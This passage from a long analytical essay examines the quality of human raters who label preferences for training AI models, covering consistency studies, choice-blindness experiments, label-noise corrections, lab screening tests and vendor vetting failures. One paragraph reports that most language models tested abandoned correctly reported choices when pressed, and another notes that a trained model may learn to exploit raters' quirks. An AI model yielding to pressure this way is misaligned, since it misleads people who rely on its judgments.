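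The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. A lab that dropped the less consistent half would raise its average by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points. The paper's abstract incorrectly presents the full gap as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

The flipped verdicts come from simulations of small panels, which an appendix describes as repeated draws of five raters. A prompt counts as harmful if most raters score it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of only consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of only inconsistent raters changed it on 11. Using any half of the raters would change some verdicts on close prompts, so a useful benchmark would be the number of changes from dropping a random half.

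The inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, and buying more labels from the same people would not correct this. But the data can't show whether the lenient or the strict raters are right. If the strict ones are wrong, a lab that keeps only them will train a model that refuses harmless requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering on consistency improves reward models.

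Stronger evidence of poor ratings comes from people rating the same thing more than once. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, a range that reasonable taste can't explain. In PluriHarms, when the same rater scored two wordings of what the researchers judged to be the same request, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases.

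Age, education, politics, personality measures and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so they would be of little help to a lab hoping to screen out such people. The ratio also varied more from theme to theme than from rater to rater. Rewriting the questions on a troublesome theme might therefore help more than replacing the raters.

### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

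Wu also tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they report. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of AI answers, picked the one they preferred and explained their choice on the next page. In four trials per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. The page had no "A" or "B" label and did not show the other answer.

The raters failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters missed all four of theirs. One rater had preferred an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page swapped in the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the rater praised it as specific and accurate. Raters' explanations for swapped answers were as long as those for answers they had actually chosen, and took as long to write.

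The raters made their choices before the swap, and the interface recorded them correctly, so the result does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Real labelling platforms don't swap answers, and the experiment shows how weakly people remember or hold a choice after making it. A rater who had a good reason for choosing A could forget that reason within a minute. About 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some may have kept quiet because they assumed a fault in the website or feared losing their pay.

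The result matters more for checks that rely on explanations. Some raters wrote sensible reasons for a choice they had never made, so a written justification is weak evidence that someone chose carefully. A vendor's reviewer who reads only the justification could approve a label from Ruth, Carl or someone who clicked the wrong button. A better test would be to ask raters to compare the same pair again with the answers swapped.

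Replacing people with AI judges does not remove the problem. Wu gave fifteen language models a similar test, and nine almost always corrected a false statement about which answer they had picked. But when the experimenter reported the choice correctly and then pressed the models to change it, most gave in. The median rate of giving in was 91% across thirteen of the models.

### Repairing labels after collection

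A lab that already has poor labels can drop some, give them less weight or change how it trains on them. Dropping is the simplest. Gao and colleagues discarded every pair on which the preference was less than 80% certain. This removed over half the data but produced better models when the errors were concentrated on close pairs. When labels were flipped regardless of content, filtering made no difference, because the remaining pairs had the same share of wrong labels. The researchers calculated certainty from the true scores, which a lab does not have.

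Xu and colleagues keep all the pairs and change the penalty used in training. Their method estimates, for each pair, the probability ε that the recorded label is flipped. If the model being trained gives the recorded winner a probability $p$, the method treats the probability of seeing that label as

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the model assigns the recorded winner only a 20% chance of being the better answer. The ordinary penalty is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If the label has a 40% chance of being flipped, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, and the penalty drops to 0.82. Training then pulls the model towards the recorded label only about a tenth as strongly as it would with the ordinary penalty. If the chance of a flip, ε, is above 50%, training pulls the model away from the recorded label.

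The method estimates ε from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is to the model, and the gap between the model's scores for them. With 10% of the labels in HH_Golden flipped, the method had a win rate of 89%, compared with 34% for ordinary training. With 40% flipped, the win rates were 79% and 27%. For an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with 40% flipped, they were 68.5% and 56%.

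The gains almost disappear when nobody has flipped any labels. On the original HH_Golden data, the method won 88.7% of comparisons, while ordinary training won 87.0%. On UltraFeedback it did no better than ordinary training (66.9% against 67.0%). The large gains also came under favourable conditions, since Xu and colleagues had made the flips depend on features like length, and the correction searched for a pattern in length. Ruth's errors would be harder to find because they depend on whether the better-written proof is also correct, which can't be determined from a proof's length or the smoothness of its wording.

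When several people label each pair, a lab can also estimate which raters to trust. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid and Skene's 1979 method to preference labels, with ties as a third possible label. They use the estimated reliabilities to decide which answer won each pair, and give more weight in training to pairs where the reliable raters agree.

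The experiments compared training with the weighting to standard training on two datasets, two base models and three training methods, using benchmarks that measure how often the trained model's answers beat another model's. The weighting improved results in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. Most were small. With direct preference optimization on Llama-3-8B, the win rate on one benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The biggest gains came with a training method called SimPO. On one dataset, standard SimPO did worse than no training at all, and the weighting recovered part of the loss.

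It is unclear whether the gains come from recognising good raters. The method classified 29% of the pairs in one dataset as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% for a simple vote, so part of the benefit may come from discarding contested pairs. Filtering on raters' stated confidence gave about half the gain on the benchmark that rose to 46.6%, but none on another. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. The method still improved most results.

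The method would rank two raters like Ruth above a mathematician, as Dawid and Skene's original would. Adverse selection makes this more likely by raising the share of unskilled raters.

*Users as Annotators* uses one stronger and one weaker model to write the answers, so it doesn't have to rely on agreement between raters. If attentive people prefer the stronger model 74% of the time, a user who reads only half the pairs will prefer it 62% of the time, and one who never reads will prefer it 50%. The paper simulated 400 users who labelled 50 pairs each. Keeping the 80% who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 points across four settings, for example from 63% to 67%.

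With only fifty labels, the share of a user's choices that go to the stronger model varies by about 6 or 7 percentage points through luck alone, so the method often fails to distinguish a user at 62% from one at 74%. When one model wrote both answers, filtering gained nothing, although knowing exactly which users were attentive would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%. The simulated users also followed the method's own assumptions, with a reward model making the attentive choices and coin flips making the rest, so the simulation included no users who read carefully but judged badly.

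If a lab knows what its raters are biased towards, it can counteract the bias directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* adds training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is labelled as the worse one. A lab could do this for length, or for polished but faulty proofs if it can find someone with the skill to write them, which the original raters lacked.

### The missing comparison

An obvious test would be to have skilled and unskilled raters label the same pairs, train one model on each set of labels and compare the results. Very few such tests seem to have been published, and none of the experiments described above is one. Huang and colleagues used the MultiPref dataset, which has labels from both ordinary raters and experts, but they pooled the two groups.

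Whether labs should hire cheaper raters depends partly on whether those raters' errors are random. Suppose a skilled rater costs $40 an hour and makes no errors, while an unskilled one costs $12, works at the same speed and gets 20% of labels wrong at random. On close pairs, the lab needs 2.8 times as many labels from the unskilled rater, so it spends about $33 for every $40 it would have spent on the skilled one. The unskilled rater remains the better buy until about 23% of their labels are wrong. But if unskilled raters' errors lean towards polished or long answers, collecting more of their labels won't correct the ranking on the pairs that the bias reverses.

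Flipping labels by computer cannot show whether raters' errors are more often random or systematic, because the researcher chooses the kind of error in advance. A fair comparison would also need a judge that neither group of raters had influenced, such as experts who had not labelled any of the training pairs. On mathematics and code, where people or software can check the answers, the lab could count how often each trained model answers correctly.

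## Published practice: how labs and vendors say they choose raters

Labs have had no published comparison of skilled and unskilled raters, so they have had to design their entry tests by judgment. The fullest accounts of those tests date from 2019 to 2023. The most common approach in these accounts is to hire people who agree with the lab's own researchers.

### Agreement with the researchers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early example at OpenAI. The researchers gave the vendor Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. Many pairs came from the same model and were hard to tell apart, which lowered agreement and made it harder for Scale to check its raters' work. The researchers also warned against having the same raters judge the finished model, because training on their labels may have taught it to exploit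 their quirks.

By 2022 OpenAI was testing raters itself. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it recruited contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), it collected four things from each candidate:

1. Whether the candidate flagged the same texts as sensitive as the researchers did. "Sensitive" covered anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content.
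2. How closely the candidate's rankings of several answers to a prompt matched the researchers' rankings.
3. The candidate's own answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. The topics and cultural groups for which the candidate felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the first two and an average grade of 6 on the third. These were soft cutoffs, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively. They added the fourth question because the law barred them from hiring by demographic group. It relies on self-assessment, and Gadiraju found that the weakest workers assess themselves least accurately. The test aimed to find people alert to upsetting content, so Ruth could have passed it even though she cannot judge a proof.

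A 75% cutoff is harder to meet when people disagree more about which answer in each pair is better. In Liu and colleagues' model of agreement, a perfectly careful rater matches an expert 75% of the time only if about 85% of people would choose the same answer in each pair. A lab with a high cutoff therefore has to test applicants on pairs with fairly clear winners.

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) used Mechanical Turk workers to compare the answers of finished models, not to supply training labels. They admitted only people in six English-speaking countries who had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more. At first they also required the Masters badge, but dropped it because badge holders cost more and did not do noticeably better work.

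To build the test, four researchers compared pairs of answers to 200 prompts from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They chose ten pairs that took careful reading to judge and on which all four agreed. Applicants had to match the researchers on more than 85% of the ten, with half credit for answering "neither", and explain each choice in writing. The researchers rejected people whose explanations made no sense, and kept 29 of 1,000 applicants.

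On ten questions, a score above 85% allows at most one wrong answer. If a rater always picks one of the two answers, her chance of passing depends on her accuracy as follows:

| Accuracy on such questions | Chance of at least nine right out of ten |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.1% |
| 60% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 91% |

The test rejects a quarter of the people who are right 90% of the time. If good applicants are rare, many of those who pass can also be guessers. Suppose 25 of the 1,000 were right 95% of the time and the rest clicked at random. About 23 of the good raters and 10 of the guessers would pass, so nearly a third of those passing would be guessers unless their written reasons gave them away. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 18, about 23 good raters would still pass, but probably no guessers.

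### Writing samples, peers and easy questions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic chose raters without testing agreement. Its researchers conjectured that people who wrote well and held more interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They invited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who held the Masters badge, then reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific, who supplied about 80% of the data, and kept a list of those whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied.

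This took little effort, because a researcher can assess a conversation by reading it, without an answer key. But the link between writing and judgment is only a conjecture in the paper, and Ruth, who favours polished proofs, may well write polished prose. The 20 people who did most of the work each supplied about 4% of the data on average, so one person's habits could affect the model.

The researchers measured agreement afterwards, and it averaged about 63%, which they called poor. In Liu and colleagues' model, raters who were careful 87% of the time would produce that figure if about 77% of people would choose the same answer in each pair. Raters who were careful only 41% of the time would also produce it if 90% of people would choose the same answer. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's raters were careless or the pairs were hard to judge.

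Meta's tests for Llama 2, in 2023, seem to have been broader. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of the public documentation of six model families, quotes Meta's description of a test in several stages. Candidates answered questions on grammar, reading comprehension, writing style and sensitive topics, graded answers to prompts, and wrote their own answers. The description covers people who wrote example answers for the model to imitate, and Chalkidis could not establish whether the raters who supplied Meta's 1.4 million comparisons took the same tests.

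Researchers can screen raters without using an answer key by comparing them with each other. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the vendor Pareto supplied judges for debates between AI models. They trained for a week on 24 questions, seeing the right answer after each one, and were screened during a second week. The researchers removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose explanations were rated "low". The two measures ranked people similarly. The researchers did not select by accuracy because that would have meant using the answers to the study's hard questions. Judges earned $35 an hour throughout, including training and tests, so good candidates had no financial reason to avoid the screening.

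A rule that removes the bottom quarter of raters does so no matter how good they all are. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it also favours raters who make the same mistakes.

Some tests check only for attention. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a study in which online workers wrote and compared answers, with three screening questions mixed into each worker's 15 writing tasks. The questions asked how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry", what a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes, and for a recipe using eggs and tomatoes. Any answer to the first containing "3" or "three" passed. These questions catch people who type nonsense, but a current chatbot would pass all three.

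*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset on the safety of AI answers, reports that a company called AIJet employed 70 full-time raters and that inspectors accepted a batch of labels only if agreement reached 90%. The raters and the researchers still kept disagreeing about what counted as harmless, including whether an incorrect answer was necessarily harmful and how an assistant should discuss gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers traced the disputes to their own criteria, which were too simple. A lab that had blamed the raters and replaced them would have lost experienced people and kept the faulty instructions.

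### What labs and researchers disclose now

Labs have since published much less. Chalkidis graded the documentation of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on ten questions, including how each company hires, selects and prepares raters. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever given detailed answers, and only for early models. OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (August 2025) added nothing about choosing raters. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say that several data-work platforms engage and manage the workers, and Google's Gemini documents mention diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in some projects.

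None of this explains how a lab verifies a specialist's expertise. Chalkidis suggests that companies may be withholding details to protect trade secrets, that their documents now focus on new capabilities, and that AI-generated feedback has replaced much human feedback. But labs still buy specialist ratings on a large scale, so the shift to AI feedback can explain only part of the lack of detail.

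Academic researchers disclose more, though not consistently. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 natural language processing (NLP) papers published between 2018 and 2025. An AI model extracted the details, and it agreed with answers that people had settled by discussion about as well as two people agreed with each other. Papers described some screening of crowd workers for quality in 24.3% of tasks from 2018 to 2021 and 17.9% from 2022 to 2025.

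The fall is misleading because those are shares of all tasks, including the many that used no crowd workers. Tasks done purely by crowd workers fell from 47% to 25% of the total over the same period, so the share of them with some description of screening must have risen, from about half to roughly two thirds. The exact figure depends on how one counts tasks that mixed crowd workers with other people. Reports of rater training also became more common, rising from 13% of the earlier tasks to 21% of the later ones.

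The share of tasks for which papers reported using people with specialised knowledge nearly doubled, from 19% to 37%. Readers can't tell from a description such as "medical experts" whether anyone tested the raters on the task. Papers that used raters to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used them to build datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that authors who do not mention a practice may still have followed it. They searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mention human labelling, so the rates for the whole field are probably lower.

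### A 1% acceptance rate

Vendors publish acceptance rates instead of test results. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants to its worldwide pool, a rate bianet compares to the Ivy League's. Applicants to Mercor and its competitors take a video interview with an AI avatar. According to bianet, the software assesses the technical depth of their answers and treats filler words, pace and enunciation as signs of how logically they think.

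An acceptance rate depends on how many people apply, how many places there are, and how the vendor chooses. A vendor with 500 places and 25,000 applicants accepts 2% even if it chooses at random. In that case, the people it accepts are on average no better than those it rejects. Advertising the job more widely would make the vendor look more selective without changing who does the work. Meta's rate of 29 in 1,000 has the same problem. If every applicant had been right only 60% of the time, about 46 would have passed the ten-question test, more than Meta kept.

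Castro-Pires and Georgiadis showed that when a test stays the same, a falling pass rate means the applicants are getting worse. A vendor whose acceptance rate fell from 2% to 1% with the same interview could still advertise the drop as a sign of higher standards.

Mercor's figure is also hard to reconcile with its chief executive's claim that experts are in short supply. If they are, either nearly all of the 98% of applicants it rejects are unsuitable, or its interview turns away many people the labs would want. On Reddit, people with doctorates and experienced raters complain that they can't get a contract and see no pattern in who does. An unreliable interview could explain these complaints, but people who were rightly rejected might make them too.

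A lab could test whether a vendor's interview picks better raters by asking the vendor to admit a small random sample of the people it would normally reject, without telling anyone who they are. If they do as well as the vendor's chosen raters on hidden questions with known answers, the interview adds nothing. A screen on speech could easily fail this test, because fluent speakers are not necessarily good at spotting a gap in a proof. Some platforms have also let in people who were not who they claimed to be, and acceptance rates would not reveal this.

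### Generalists and specialist prompts

A lab also has to decide which rater gets which prompt. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Google had changed the rules for contractors rating Gemini's answers. They had been allowed to skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Under the new rules, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the specialist knowledge. They could still skip prompts in a few cases, such as when information was missing.

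Skipping lets a rater use what she knows about her own skill on each item, which no entry test can do. Suppose a generalist knows the subject of 70% of prompts, and rates those correctly 90% of the time and the rest 55% of the time. If she skips the subjects she doesn't know, 90% of her labels are right, compared with 79.5% if she rates everything. Her errors on unfamiliar subjects may also be biased, since someone who can't judge an answer's content will tend to judge its style.

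There are reasons for the rule too. Raters paid by the task could otherwise skip prompts that look slow, and unpopular prompts may then go unrated. A generalist can also usefully judge the style and format of a medical answer, and Google said it collected ratings on these as well as on content. The harm depends mostly on how Google uses the notes. It loses little if it gives flagged ratings no weight on questions of fact, but if it ignores the notes, its data will include ratings that the raters had said were guesses.

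The other reported change came from xAI, which makes the Grok models and calls its raters tutors. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that the company had asked its tutors to take tests to sort them into specialist roles, and then cut about 500 people from its data team, mostly generalists. At the same time, xAI announced that it would hire ten times as many specialists. Testing people who already work for a lab is unusual, because the lab has their past labels, a much larger sample of their work than any test. But labels on general prompts may be poor evidence of whether someone can judge chemistry. Tests that threaten people's jobs also give them a strong reason to use a chatbot, and may prompt those with the best alternatives to leave first.

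### Agreement as conformity

The main objection to testing whether applicants agree with a lab's researchers is that it rewards thinking like the researchers, which is not the same as judging well. Suppose an applicant has settled, sensible tastes in condolence letters that match the researchers' on 60% of pairs. She would pass Meta's test 4.6% of the time, the same rate as an incompetent rater who is right 60% of the time, so the researchers could not tell the two apart by their scores.

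Meta's rule that all four researchers had to agree filters out some pairs that are matters of taste, but not all. Four independent judges would agree 15.5% of the time on a pair that divides people 60 to 40, compared with 65.6% on a pair that divides them 90 to 10. If the 200 prompts had produced equal numbers of each kind, nearly a fifth of the unanimous pairs would be ones that divide people 60 to 40. Four colleagues who share a background would agree on such pairs even more often.

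The defense of testing people against the designers' own labels is that the lab is entitled to its own standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes three roles for raters. In the "extension" role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers may overrule them whenever they disagree. In the "evidence" role, raters provide information about something independent of the lab, such as whether an answer is true or what the public finds offensive. In the "authority" role, raters help decide how the model should behave because they represent the wider population. For Coyne, testing people against the designers' labels clearly belongs to the extension role.

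OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were aligning InstructGPT with a specific group's preferences, including their own, and not with human values in general. They told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Nobody could have held both orders of priority as a personal conviction, so the raters' job was to apply whichever standard the lab set at the time. A company that wants its model to follow its policy on medical advice can reasonably hire people who apply that policy correctly.

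The reply is much weaker when the question has an answer the lab does not know. If the researchers can't judge proofs, raters who agree with them will be wrong about the same proofs. In the evidence role, the lab should choose people for their knowledge and test them against something better than its own opinion. For questions about what the public likes, Coyne argues that even agreement among raters is the wrong check, because raters drawn from a divided population ought to disagree. In the authority role, the lab would need a random or representative sample, and screening by agreement would undo the selection that gave the sample its standing.

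Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into separate questions and choosing raters differently for each one. For an answer about a drug, specialists could judge the dosage, trained staff could check the answer against company policy, and a representative sample could say which wording they found kinder. This would cost more than buying one overall preference from one person, but it would stop a lab from selecting raters who agree with its researchers and then presenting their labels as what people in general prefer. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic and Alibaba have described their training in terms of human values.

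### Certified experts who disagree

Specialists should be the best source of evidence about the quality of AI outputs, but their credentials do not guarantee that they will agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice cases. Each then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written it.

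The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.40 as poor. The eight factors scored between 0.087 and 0.295. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556, which is fair at best. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that might encourage suicide, where a lab most needs a dependable label, than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

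The lowest figure was for boundaries, or how clearly the AI stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, and explained in a later interview that an answer deserved a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the second gave a 4. Each applied their own standard consistently, so neither was careless or unqualified.

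The study involved only three people, and part of the disagreement comes from the scale. A psychiatrist who marks every answer one point lower than a colleague would still choose the same answer from any pair, so comparisons would hide that difference. They would not remove the dispute over boundaries. The strict psychiatrist gave so many answers a 2 that two picked at random would both have that mark about 85% of the time, leaving this expert little basis for choosing between them on that factor.

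A licence check would admit all three psychiatrists, and dropping whoever agreed least with the others would remove a coherent clinical view. Jafari and colleagues concede that longer training together might have produced more uniform ratings, but the interviews suggest that the remaining differences came from how each psychiatrist practises. A lab could settle the dispute over boundaries by stating in its instructions whether the model must remind users that it is an AI. It cannot settle by policy how much risk an answer poses to a suicidal user, because that depends on what happens to the user. If the lab hires a single psychiatrist for such questions, the model learns that person's clinical approach, which the lab cannot identify from the licence.

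## Case reports and surveys: failed vetting, traded accounts and raters' own accounts

A lab that asks a vendor for experts has to trust the vendor's checks. The best-known apparent failure of such checks is in Scale AI's work for Google. In June 2025 Sam Blum of the business magazine Inc. reported on internal Scale documents about Bulba Experts, a programme that promised specialists to train Google's models. According to Landymore's summary of the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, raters flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, wrong information and reasoning generated by ChatGPT.

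Former contractors told Blum that Scale paid for much of this because it couldn't catch everyone, and that some people came back after Scale had removed them. Clients had asked for raters with particular degrees, but a former manager who reviewed raters' work said nobody verified the degrees. The same manager recalled that Scale's allocation team once put 800 spammers into the group.

The case involved both hidden skill and hidden effort, so checking degrees would have solved only part of the problem. Anyone who reads gibberish can reject it, so if Scale paid for gibberish, too few people were reading the work, and fluent wrong answers probably got through much more easily.

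Scale's countermeasures were crude. Memos told staff to refuse or remove contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, and supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect AI-written text. Excluding a country removes its honest raters along with its spammers, and the vendor learns nothing about the raters who remain.

A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before anything reached customers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the former contractors, because Scale could have paid for a spammer's work and then discarded it, in which case Scale lost the money and Google's data stayed clean. The leak is good evidence of the work Scale received, but the harm to Google depends on how much spam remained in the work Scale delivered,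 and Scale gave no figure for that.

A second leak that month came from Scale's own files. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider reviewed dozens of Google Docs from projects for Meta, Google and xAI that Scale had left open to the public, some of them editable. Business Insider also found that Scale had listed individual contractors as "high quality" or as suspected of "cheating". The lists support Scale's claim that it looked for cheats. They also show that a vendor can have assessments of individual raters that a lab buying their labels would want.

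In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, on casilli.fr, the sociologist Antonio Casilli argues that the leaks prove Scale's "expert" programmes hired in bulk without proper vetting, and that Scale deliberately mismatched workers and tasks to justify low pay. The reported documents support the claim about vetting much better than the one about motive, because a vendor in a hurry would produce the same mismatches by accident.

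### What a vendor gains by keeping a bad rater

Google could not see how skilled Scale's raters were or how carefully Scale had vetted them. A vendor that sells by volume may gain little from rejecting people.

Mercor's finances give a rough idea of the sums. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, relays a report in The Information that Mercor pays its contractors about two thirds of its revenue. On those terms, a lab that pays $60 for an hour of rating sends $40 to the rater and $20 to the vendor. Suppose the vendor knows that a rater's work is worthless, and the lab spots a bad hour and refuses to pay for it with probability d. If the vendor keeps her on, it expects to make

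$$60(1-d) - 40 = 20 - 60d$$

dollars an hour. This is positive unless the lab catches more than a third of her bad hours. In general, the lab has to catch a share equal to the vendor's gross margin. Mercor's margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If that forecast is right, labs would eventually have to catch more than half of the bad work to make it unprofitable.

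The calculation is even less favourable if the vendor can pass the loss on to the rater. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, relaying reporting by Rest of World, says that Outlier's terms allow it to withhold "some or all amounts accrued" from a contributor when it decides there has been a violation. A vendor that withholds the $40 whenever the lab refuses to pay the $60 never loses money on a bad rater. The threat of losing pay discourages spamming only among raters who expect to be caught.

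A vendor has less reason to keep a bad rater when a good replacement is available, because it loses only the cost of screening the replacement. The temptation to keep bad raters is therefore strongest when raters are scarce, as Mercor's chief executive says specialists are. Vendors also want repeat business. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models, so if even one of them noticed bad labels and left, the loss would hurt.

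There is some direct evidence that vendors reward volume. In a job advert titled *Growth Recruiter, High Volume*, Scale AI sought someone to find "quality candidates" and meet "hiring and activation goals", which are easiest to measure by counting people. Stronger evidence comes from DiPLab, a Paris research collective that studied Outlier for two years. Workers told its researcher Thomas Le Bonniec that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026). Working 16 of those hours without a break would leave less than five minutes per task. Outlier may have checked the tasks as well, but a bonus like this rewards people for reading less.

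### Why buyers left Scale

Google and OpenAI both cut back their work with Scale in the summer of 2025, but apparently not over quality. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI began doing so days after Meta invested billions in Scale and hired its founder. Scale had done only a small part of OpenAI's data work. Sacra's investor-research note, *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, attributes the departures to Meta's purchase of a 49% stake. Customers give a vendor their unreleased model outputs and scoring guides, and few labs want a rival to part-own the company that holds them.

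Sacra also states that Google had planned to spend about $200 million on Scale in 2025. If so, Google was ready to keep buying heavily after the Bulba Experts period. Scale's safeguards may have worked and the labels may have been good. Google may also have been unable to judge the labels' quality, or may have found other vendors no better.

Similarly, Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach there in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子's article. Customers can see a leak or a change of owner and react within days, but they may never learn that a batch of labels was done carelessly.

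Vendors have still grown rapidly. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) compares this with about $29 billion for Scale when Meta bought in and an estimated $24 billion for Surge AI. These valuations reflect the sales investors expect, so they are little evidence of whether vetting has improved.

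Mercor now has more than 100 customers and expects less than a third of its revenue to come from model builders by 2030. It also plans an office in Asia and wants Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A bank that buys ratings to adapt an open model probably has less practice at checking labels than OpenAI, so the vendor's vetting will matter more as customers become less expert.

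Foody (2026), announcing the funding in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts it as an advantage that labs and other companies use the same network of experts and the same evaluation methods. This is also a risk for a customer worried about hidden skill, because if people from one pool write both the training data and the test, an error they share raises the model's score, much as OpenAI's researchers feared in 2019.

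### Accounts for sale

Even careful vetting fails if someone other than the person vetted does the work. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, the reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers posed as participants in online groups where people trade accounts on rating platforms. Outlier accounts came up most often, but people also offered accounts on CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. Some sellers offer workers in poorer countries accounts registered in richer ones. Other account holders keep their accounts, hire someone abroad to do the rating and split the pay.

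Outlier pays by location, which explains the demand for traded accounts. One trader advertised an account that he said paid $35 an hour. When the reporters posed as an account holder, they offered 40% of the pay to whoever did the work. At that share, the worker would earn $14 an hour, more than Outlier's top rate for Swahili work in Tanzania, and the account holder would collect $21 an hour without working.

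Seven people replied to the reporters' offer, six of them from Kenya, where many people had worked for Remotasks before it closed. One said he rated answers in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and that the Canadian owner of his current account gave him 50%. Another described a team of raters working under him.

Labels from traded accounts need not be bad. One of the Kenyan raters pointed out that Outlier suspends accounts for poor work, so an account holder has a reason to hire someone competent. A mathematician in Nairobi may judge proofs better than the Canadian whose name is on the account. But AlgorithmWatch had only the raters' own word for their skill, and some tasks depend on who the rater is. If a lab wants an American doctor's clinical judgment or a Canadian's preference between two condolence letters, a rater in Nairobi using that person's account cannot supply it.

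Account trading most weakens checks that compare raters with each other. If three accounts label every item and the majority decides, a person who runs two of them decides every result. Hidden golden questions are more reliable because they test whoever is doing the work, while an entry test or a licence covers only the person who signed up.

Outlier did not directly answer when AlgorithmWatch asked whether the people who sign up are the people who do the work. Its spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting, and that the company investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them as necessary. Some of the reporting supports this. The man with the team complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and an American student in Germany who works for Outlier said it had begun banning many more people.

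Closer identity checks have also drawn privacy complaints. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in four European countries, alleging that Outlier makes workers repeat identity and face checks without explanation and that up to 19 trackers record keystrokes and mouse movements. Scale called the complaints unfounded. In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, it says it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud, tells workers about them and requires their consent. A vendor can hardly tie each label to a person without some monitoring, and raters with good alternatives can most easily refuse it.

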